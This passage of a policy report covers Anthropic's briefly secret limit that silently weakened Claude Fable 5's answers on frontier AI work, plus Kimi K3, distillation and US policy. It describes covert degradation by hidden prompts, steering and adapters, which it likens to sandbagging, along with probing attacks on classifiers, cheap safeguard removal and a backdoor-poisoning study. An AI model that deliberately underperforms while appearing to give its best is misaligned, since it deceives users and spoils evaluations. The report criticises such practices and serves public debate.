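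Anthropic gave way quickly, telling reporters on 10 June that it would make the limit visible and apologising for "the wrong tradeoff". By the next day it had published a fuller explanation and rewritten the relevant parts of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. A changelog at the front of the card records the replacement.

Some press accounts misdescribed the limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would silently switch to a less capable model, but Anthropic's original text ruled that out. Gizmodo described a guardrail against using Fable to train other AI models, which a reader could easily take to mean distillation. The system card treats distillation and frontier development as separate triggers, and the distillation safeguard was visible from the first day.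 A rival company is distilling if it collects Fable's answers to maths problems to train a chatbot, but not if one of its engineers asks Fable why a training run on 1,000 chips keeps stalling.

### How to weaken a model for a single request

Anthropic named three methods for limiting Fable's effectiveness. The simplest is to change the prompt. Before a flagged request reaches the model, Anthropic's software can add an instruction that the user never sees, such as one to give only general advice.

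Another method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. König and colleagues used a similar technique to weaken refusals in their experiments on subliminal learning. At each step the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $h$, and steering adds a multiple of a pattern $v$ associated with some behaviour:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

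The remaining method is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. In one common form, the firm replaces a large table of parameters $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A firm can train such an addition to make a model worse at designing chips, then switch it on for flagged requests and off for all others.

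Anthropic did not reveal which methods it used or how much worse Fable's answers became. It expected little effect on the model's behaviour beyond the targeted skill. But it acknowledged that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning and what it calls apparent distress in the model. It says the version it launched did not increase the signs of distress. The prototypes show that weakening one skill can disrupt a model more broadly, and Anthropic published no test of whether related skills also got worse in the final version.

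Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in every million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on a particular organisation depends on how heavily it uses Claude. If the affected 0.1% each sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for 1,000 of the million requests, and Fable would weaken its help on up to 30% of them. If they each sent 50 times the average, the share would be 0.6%. A team would probably notice weaker help on 30% of its requests, but could easily attribute 0.6% to chance.

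### Anthropic's case for the limit

Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms mainly restrain people who intend to follow them. Anthropic built the restriction into the product, hoping to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Anthropic also imposed the limit for safety reasons. It worried about speeding up AI development in general, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, though it admitted that it was unsure how severe these risks were. In the original system card, it linked the new limit to recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. Yet it also reported that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers and had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's own progress. These positions are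 compatible, because a model can save a rival months of work without replacing anyone, but they suggest that the speed-up Anthropic was withholding was still fairly modest.

After the reversal, Anthropic added a national-security reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up, for instance by optimising their chips. This is a good reason to refuse an engineer at a Chinese chip company, but not to give an American university worse help.

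None of these reasons requires secrecy, for which Anthropic had a separate argument. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, it said, can be narrower, with "very few false positives", and can be released sooner. If attackers can work out which requests a safeguard blocks, the firm has to block a wider range than it is concerned about, including more innocent requests, so that small changes of wording don't get past it.

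The concern about probing is realistic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that the UK AI Security Institute had published an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, using each flag from the classifier as a guide. An attacker needs only one request to learn whether a wording gets past a visible safeguard, but has to work out whether the answers have got worse if the safeguard is silent. If Fable normally succeeds at 80% of some kind of task and the limit lowers this to 70%, the attacker would need to try about 290 tasks with each of two wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

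If the limit lowered the success rate to 40%, about 23 tasks per wording would be enough to detect it. A silent limit is therefore hard to detect only if it is mild, and a mild limit does little to slow a rival. A large company could also afford the testing more easily than a doctoral student could.

### Mistakes that nobody can report

Anthropic's safeguards have often flagged harmless requests, and users' complaints have helped the company improve them. Users cannot complain about a silent limit because they do not know when it has affected them. The essay on silent safeguards also raises the concern that Anthropic could gradually widen such a limit without anyone outside noticing. Users who found Fable worse at some task could not tell whether Anthropic had extended the limit or the model itself had become worse.

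Anthropic could look for mistakes itself. It retains all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. But its staff would have to judge from a request alone whether someone was building a rival to Claude or writing a thesis, while the user could tell them. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of the retention requirement.

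The changes to the visible safeguards show the value of complaints. Developers objected loudly to the interruptions, and some customers of a company that routes requests among models wanted to rely less on Claude. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Some of this improvement may have come from narrower rules rather than better classifiers, but either way customers had been able to point out the problem.

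### Spoiled tests and experiments

Silent weakening can also distort measurements of what a model can do. Safeguards can affect benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although they are the same underlying model. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Anthropic could report that figure because the switch left a record. An outside tester who ran into a silent limit would see a lower score and conclude that the model was less capable.

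That error would matter most in research on how far AI can speed up its own development. Governments and independent researchers want early warning of this, and their tests would naturally include the work that Anthropic had listed, such as building a pretraining pipeline. They could publish a reassuring result that reflected the limit rather than the model's ability. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of its models without the usual safeguards, which protects their tests but not those of academics who simply buy access.

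Researchers also use Claude to write the code for their experiments. If a laboratory asks Fable to program two training methods for comparison, and the classifier flags only the one that needs more machines, Fable may write a slower or less reliable version of that program. The laboratory could then reject the better method and publish the wrong conclusion, misleading even readers who had never used Fable. There is no evidence that this happened while the invisible limit was briefly in place, but a silent limit would leave very little evidence if it had.

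### Safety research near the boundary

Anthropic said its limit was narrow and would not affect the vast majority of coding work. But much AI safety research involves the same tasks as making AI more capable. To test whether removing texts on dangerous biology from the training data makes a model safer, a researcher has to build a pretraining pipeline. Studying the internal workings of a large model may require software that spreads it over many machines. A classifier can recognise these tasks far more easily than the purpose behind them.

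The essayist asked friends in safety research whether their work would trigger the limit. Almost none could tell, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. Delaying safety research works against Anthropic's own aim, because the company was worried about developers without adequate safeguards, and outside safety researchers might help supply them.

Visible limits interfere with research in the same way, but researchers can respond to them. After the reversal, a reader of the essay reported being switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader thought Opus did the work well and would not have noticed the switch without the notice. A researcher who sees such a notice can carry on, rephrase the question or use another company's model.

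### Who may do AI research

Making the limit visible did not address the objection that one company was deciding who could use the best public model for AI research. The Decoder reports that Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds open models, described Anthropic's message as "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. He gave the example of researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

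Jeremy Howard, who runs the non-profit research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic restricted other people's use of Fable for frontier research but not its own, so it was still advancing the technology whose pace worried it. He proposed the opposite rule, under which the leading firm could not use its best model for frontier development but everyone else could. He argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival only slightly behind could use the model to catch up and then move ahead. The rule would have to apply to a different firm each time the lead changed, and someone would have to decide which firm was leading. Howard's criticism of Anthropic holds up better than his remedy, because a company that wants to slow AI development in general should also limit itself.

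The effect on competition could build up over time. Suppose a firm's best model lets its researchers work 20% faster, while rivals with older models gain 10%. In a year, the firm would do work that would have taken 14.4 months at the old pace, and its rivals would do 13.2 months' worth, so the firm's lead would grow by more than a month. Anthropic's own estimates of acceleration were still modest in June 2026, so the limit alone was unlikely to decide who led the industry. It would matter more if later models sped up research much further and Anthropic kept the same rule.

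Anthropic can reasonably reply that no company has to help its competitors, and that customers denied Fable's help still had Opus 4.8 and other firms' models. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that Anthropic was within its rights. If advanced AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, giving every developer the best tools for building it could also be reckless.

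But Anthropic's right to refuse customers does not make it a suitable judge of other developers' safety. It gains commercially when it classes a rival's work as dangerous, and the safeguard as described applies to types of work, regardless of how careful the developer is. Lambert found the limit hard to distinguish from a way of protecting Anthropic's market position, particularly because the company was open about how it handled hacking and biology. An exemption for vetted laboratories, like the access Anthropic gives some biologists, would fit the safety reason better. Letting an outside body decide who qualifies could reduce the conflict of interest.

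### Doubt beyond the affected requests

A secret limit on 0.03% of traffic can make a much larger group of people suspicious. Suppose 3% of requests concern machine learning. In every million requests, 30,000 would come from people who wondered whether the limit had affected their answer, and it would have affected about 300. For the other 29,700, the worry would be wrong, but the users couldn't find that out. Some would double-check good answers, and others would blame ordinary mistakes on a secret limit.

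Anthropic had disclosed the limit, which made it less secretive than one revealed only by a leak. But in the launch post, Anthropic listed the areas its classifiers covered and promised that users would know when a switch occurred, so readers had good reason to think the list was complete. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Users who learned about this one could reasonably wonder whether there were others that Anthropic had not announced.

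Ordinary training also changes a model's answers without telling users each time, for example by making it more cautious about medicine. That is less troubling because everyone gets the same model, and outsiders can test it and publish what they find. The invisible limit applied only when a classifier flagged a request, and it served its purpose only if the user did not recognise the result.

Lambert praised Anthropic for its quick reversal, but added on 11 June that the change "does not fully address the trust that has been broken".

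### Refusal, visible switching and silent weakening

| | Refusal | Visible switch to another model | Silent weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | No answer, with a reason | The best answer of a less capable model | A deliberately worse answer that looks like the model's best |
| Honesty about each request | Yes | Yes | No |
| What someone probing the limit learns | Whether each attempt worked, at once | Whether each attempt worked, at once | Little, without many tests |
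| How a mistake comes to light | The customer sees it | The customer sees it | The firm has to find it |

The only advantage of silently weakening the model's answers is robustness, and that depends on deceiving the customer. A bank may keep its fraud detection methods secret, but customers can see when it stops a payment. Fable's customers got an answer they had good reason to believe was the model's best, and presumably paid the full price of $50 per million output tokens for it.

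AI safety researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately performs below its ability, and they treat it as a warning sign. They usually worry that a model might do this in pursuit of its own goals, but here the developer caused it. The essay stressed that this did not make Anthropic comparable to a hostile AI system, but observed that the user would experience both in much the same way.

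The same author asked why, if silent limits are so robust, Anthropic did not use them against hacking and biological weapons, where the harm could be greater. One good reason is that innocent people would also get the weakened answers. If a hospital asked Fable to look for flaws in its network and Fable silently gave a weakened answer, the hospital might believe that the network was secure. After a refusal, it would at least know to turn to another tool or a human expert. A false answer does more harm when the work is more important, so silent limits are least acceptable in the areas that most need safeguards.

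Refusal and visible switching are about equally honest, and the better choice depends on the customer. Someone chatting with Claude will usually prefer an answer from Opus to none. A researcher running an experiment may prefer a refusal, because changing models halfway through would spoil the comparison. Under the revised safeguard, Anthropic's own applications switch models and tell the user, while the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead.

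A firm that still feared probing could delay the notice. If it told customers only at the end of each day how many of their requests the safeguard had affected, an attacker who needed 1,000 successive results from one account would have to wait almost three years. Using many accounts at once would shorten the wait, and an honest researcher might still waste a day on weakened answers. But daily notice would be better than none, because researchers could throw out the affected work and complain. Immediate notice would be better still, because it lets customers stop before relying on the answer.

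### The price of visibility and the rule since June

Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, but it has not published how many more. The revised section of the system card drops the 0.03% estimate without replacing it. Anthropic acknowledges in that section that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable sooner.

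The visible version could affect many more requests than estimated and still be better for customers as a whole. At ten times the original estimate, 3,000 requests in a million would go to Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best generally available model until Fable's launch. Customers would know which requests these were and that the other 997,000 were unaffected. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

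Anthropic kept the limit on AI development work in Fable 5.1. In tests reported in that model's *System Card* (2026), blocked requests related to AI research and development went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic announced fewer interventions for Fable 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity but gave no figure for AI development. Its developer documentation lists "frontier_llm" as a separate category of refusal, so customers can at least count these blocks separately from others.

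Users of Fable 5 and 5.1 can also turn off automatic switching, according to Anthropic's help page on the setting. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit it or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic charges for requests that its development, distillation and biology safeguards block, even if Claude has not yet written anything, but does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic has not published a false positive rate for the development safeguard, either overall or for safety researchers, whose work often resembles what the safeguard is meant to block.

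## Kimi K3 and the supply of open-weight models

Some of the developers who objected to Anthropic's limit build open-weight models, and so do most of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. A restriction on Claude can therefore affect people who have never used Claude. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot launched in July 2026, is an example. American officials soon accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to make it, but anyone with enough hardware can now download, study and change K3.

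### What Moonshot released

Moonshot first offered K3 on 17 July through its own apps and API. Three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and three of its tools for training models, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

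K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of them are in 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of these for each token. This reduces computation but not memory, because every expert has to be ready for use. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A laboratory would need 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model, so most university groups will have to rent access.

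Seven companies were already selling that access through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That output price is less than a third of Fable 5's, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek the year before, was not selling its model as a discount substitute.

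Willison notes that Moonshot no longer calls its licence a modified MIT licence, though Lv describes K3's licence that way. K3's predecessor, K2, had a standard MIT licence plus a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. K3's licence is stricter. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. This could limit price competition among the large hosting companies that universities and small firms rent from, though it doesn't affect those customers directly.

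K3 came close to the best closed models. Moonshot acknowledged that K3's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tiny Core Studios' *Kimi K3 promises a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight release* (2026). Only Fable 5 beat it on AA-Briefcase, which tests AI agents on office work, and it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, GDPval-AA v2.

### The accusation and Moonshot's answer

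On 21 July, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Fable undetected (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). A fingerprint like the one Xu and colleagues designed could support Bessent's statement, but only if someone outside the government could examine the test. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

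*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to original architectural changes. He also said that a new training method let Moonshot get as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as it would otherwise have got from 40 trillion. Shen reports that another employee, Randy Xian, joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

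Anthropic had in fact launched Fable on 9 June, more than five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to train a model of this size from scratch, but a developer can train on a teacher model's answers in the last stage, after the long first stage. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February. Huang's answer is better, but it addresses a different point, because a model can have an original architecture and still learn from another company's outputs.

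Dean Ball, who had called Anthropic's invisible limit "secret sabotage", was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He attacked the release of K3 but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. K3 would probably have been a strong model even without training on the outputs of American models, though nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much weaker it would have been.

### DeepSeek R1 and the chain of models

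A closed model's capabilities can reach the public indirectly when another developer trains on its answers and publishes the resulting weights. Other people can then adapt those weights or use them to train smaller models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows how much this adaptation and further training can add when a developer permits it.

R1's MIT licence lets anyone use, change, sell and distil the model. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six existing Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. It published those models too, so people without a large cluster had models that could reason at length.

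DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after learning from R1, and 47.0% after extensive reinforcement learning without a teacher. DeepSeek, which made the teacher, ran this comparison at only one model size, but the gap is wide. A small group that is allowed to train on a strong model's reasoning can get much further than one that has to rely on trial and error.

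How R1 got its own abilities is disputed. Mahmood quotes the House committee on China, which concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had probably distilled OpenAI's models to make R1. In September 2025, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but accepted that its web data included text written by other models. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

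The distilled models were useful to researchers. Savani and colleagues used one of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher when they tested antidistillation sampling, a method meant to prevent distillation. If the House committee was right, outputs that OpenAI had forbidden others to train on helped produce that teacher model.

A restriction at the start of such a chain affects everyone further along it, and the effect is greater the more the open model depends on the closed one. Fedasiuk expects that stopping unauthorised distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* similarly says that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

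### Research that needs the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can do four things that an API does not allow, or allows only in part.

The first is to examine a model's internals, as König and colleagues did when they weakened one model's refusals. A customer who receives only text from Claude cannot do this.

Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment exactly. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tested whether models could imitate Korean survey respondents, using the closed Gemini 3.5 Flash and K-EXAONE, an open-weight model from South Korea's LG. One reason it gives for the comparison is that researchers can fix an open model's version and rerun it indefinitely, while a hosted commercial model may change. They also need to record the software and settings, since these can alter the output. But someone checking the results in 2030 will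 still be able to test the same K-EXAONE, while Google may have retired the Gemini model by then.

Private use matters most to people with confidential data. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no patient's record leaves the building. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which compares nine models on decisions about cancer treatment, gives some idea of what the hospital would sacrifice:

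| Model | Weights | Cost of the whole test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Open | $2.07 | 0.322 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | $3.73 | 0.325 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | $20.68 | 0.372 |

No other model in the comparison scored higher for the same money. Claude scored 14.5% higher than GLM-5.1 and cost five and a half times as much. Both GLM models come from Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of unauthorised distillation, so a hospital that wanted a cheap model it could run privately would have been choosing from that company's products.

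The last advantage of open weights is that users can retrain the model themselves. Firms such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune some models through their services, but they choose which models and what kinds of training to allow. With open weights, a university can remove a model's safeguards to study how they work, or teach it a language that its developer ignored. A country without a frontier laboratory can adapt an open-weight model for its own schools and courts.

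### Weights that nobody can recall

The drawback of these freedoms is that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, which is the starting point of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). If K3 has a fault, Moonshot can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas Anthropic can fix a fault in Claude for every customer at once.

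The House Homeland Security Committee gives an example from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the tool ran on a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have blocked the attacker from using it.

Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3 and 6% costs an estimated $4,400, according to the committee's report as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A small criminal group could afford that. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight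 Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026). Defenders have roughly that long to repair the flaws a closed model finds before attackers can look for them with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards.

A third danger is a hidden flaw. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Lohn (2026) cited this research in testimony to a US government commission on China. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, but a malicious developer could choose a more harmful effect. The House report also cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

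Having the weights helps outsiders look for such flaws, but they may still miss them, since a flaw may stay hidden until someone types the words that trigger it. The same difficulty applies to closed models, where outsiders have even less to examine. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by well over a hundred companies, concedes that modified versions are hard to trace once the weights are out, but warns that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

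### A late model at Z.ai and a different problem at Moonshot

The best evidence that restrictions on closed models are reducing the supply of open ones is a delay at Zhipu, or Z.ai. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

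The same article covers new American rules on chips, which took effect on 19 November. They require licences for much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The two causes are easy to confuse, so the table separates them:

| Delay | Reason given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses November | Partly the safeguards against distillation | Has happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips from the end of the year to early 2027 or later | Chip rules | Possible |
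| Moonshot's interval between major models grows from 6 months to 12 or more | Chip rules | Expected if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |

Only the first delay is evidence about distillation, and that evidence comes from one anonymous source, who called the safeguards a partial cause. The claim is plausible because Anthropic described its new defences on 12 October and Zhipu had relied on Claude's reasoning for training material. But large training runs are often late for ordinary reasons. Distillers had also begun moving to GPT-6 Astra and then Gemini, so Zhipu may have lost mainly time rather than data.

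Zhipu continued to release models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is right, the public has lost less than the delay suggests, and may have gained, because more laboratories can run a smaller model.

### American companies on Chinese models

Even a modest delay could affect many people, because Chinese open-weight models are now widely used. In April 2026, the Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP began investigating why American companies choose them. According to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the questions included whether the models came from unauthorised distillation, and whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

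The committees reported in November that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. Downloads are a rough measure, since one company may fetch the same file thousands of times and another may fetch it once and serve millions of people. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens that OpenRouter's American users requested in August. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, so they may not be typical. On the other hand, the figure leaves out every company that runs a model on its own servers.

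The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

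Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of their use of Chinese models. The developers also do not see users' conversations, because they do not control the computers that run the models. The committees agreed that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

The chairmen compared this with the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks and the $5 billion Congress later spent to remove it. DoorDash's evidence supports the comparison only in part. The company said that one model embedded in a larger system could take six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms for later versions. Users depend on Moonshot for the next model,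 which it may license more strictly or not publish at all. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, so the supply could shrink whatever American firms do about distillation.

### The missing American equivalent

The House committees concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight model with the price and performance that companies want. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

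American developers are trying to change this. Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October. A day later, the New York start-up Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, which has 501 billion. By the companies' own scores, neither matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well agents carry out command-line tasks (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

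Reflection is competing on the cost of a finished task instead. A customer pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model priced 50% higher per token costs 25% less if it needs half as many. Reflection used intensive reinforcement learning to train Beam to finish tasks with fewer tokens. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also has contracts with several US government agencies and computing agreements worth billions of dollars. Few universities or small companies could raise that much money. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models.

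Contracts against distillation make the American developers' task harder. A New York start-up that ignores the ban on training competing models could lose its accounts, damage its reputation and perhaps be sued, while a Beijing company that already buys access through resellers has much less to lose. If distillation helps as much as the firms say, the ban holds back the developers who obey it while others catch up. Better technical defences would reduce this disadvantage because they also stop people who ignore contracts, but they would not give Reflection any training data.

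### Whether the public gains or loses

On one view, restrictions shrink what the public can study. Fedasiuk favours punishing Chinese companies for fraud, but argues that if American developers made only models that nobody could distil, they would protect two or three leading laboratories while harming everyone else. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reports that nearly 200 American start-ups have opposed broad restrictions on open models, arguing that losing cheap ones would raise their costs and strengthen the large suppliers.

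In July, Ball argued the opposite, that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier models and so slow their development. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion on a model and can charge a premium only until an open model catches up. If that takes six months, the premium must bring in about $167 million a month to recover the cost. If restrictions extend the period to nine months, about $111 million a month is enough, and the firm can justify projects it would otherwise have dropped. On this view, the public waits longer for open models to match each new ability, but firms develop more of them.

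The disagreement can be written in one line. If a closed model reaches some ability at time $t$ and open models follow after a lag $L$, the public can study it at

$$t_{\text{public}} = t + L$$

Restrictions lengthen $L$, so they benefit the public only if the extra investment brings $t$ forward by more than that. If the lag grows by three months and investment makes the frontier advance 10% faster, an ability that was 33 months away would arrive at the frontier in 30, which exactly cancels the longer lag. The public would have to wait longer than before for any ability less than 33 months away, and would get only more distant ones sooner.

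Nobody has measured either quantity. GLM-5.5 is the only reported case of a longer lag, and there is no comparable evidence that a firm began a project because its defences had improved. Someone who worries about the pace of AI, as Anthropic says it does, might also see faster progress at the frontier as a drawback.

Another gap in Ball's argument is that protecting an investment leads to sharing only if the resulting abilities later reach others. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so researchers who want to inspect a model of similar ability have to wait for another developer to release one. If that developer trained its model partly on Claude's outputs, then the distillation Anthropic wants to stop is one way its investment reaches those researchers.

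OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, whose signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful extraction. Yet their own contracts make no exception for customers who distil a competing model openly. Anthropic did not sign the letter, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company opposed a blanket ban on open models.

A firm could reduce the conflict by letting anyone distil a model once it has been replaced and open models have caught up with it. By then the old model would have little commercial value, and distilling it would give people few dangerous capabilities that they could not already get from open models. Reflection, or a university, would get lawful training data, and the firm could still restrict distillation of its newest model as strictly as before.

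## United States measures against foreign distillation

AI firms can close accounts and hide reasoning traces, but they need the American government to cut a company in Beijing off from chips or freeze its money. Between April and November 2026, the White House, three security agencies and several members of Congress took up the firms' complaints. So far the government has issued instructions, warnings and advice, and the penalties for distillation are all in bills that Congress has not passed.

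### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies memorandum NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it concerns foreign entities, mostly in China, that use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) to extract capabilities from American models. Asia Times quotes Kratsios as putting the number of accounts in the tens of thousands.

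Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government promised to promote information sharing among developers, help them detect extraction and work with them on ways to hold offenders accountable. These measures include no penalties. The think tank IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the White House should add specific ways of holding distillers to account and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. In a June memorandum, the president told the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026).

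Kratsios distinguished forbidden distillation from the ordinary kind by its scale, deceptiveness and foreign origin. A professor in Ohio who collects 5,000 answers under her own name clearly falls outside that description. But agencies would need a more exact test, such as a minimum number of accounts, before they could punish anyone.

Kratsios's reasons overlap with the firms' own. He warned that distillers could sell models that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could strip out security protocols. He also said they could undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Keeping models neutral and truth-seeking in this sense is a political aim, and it is hard to see how an agency would measure the loss of those qualities.

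Since then the government has relied mainly on public accusations. Kratsios named Moonshot in July, and in September the security agencies named six Chinese companies in their joint advisory. An accusation may drive away a company's customers or investors, but it has no legal force.

### How H.R. 8283 defines an attack

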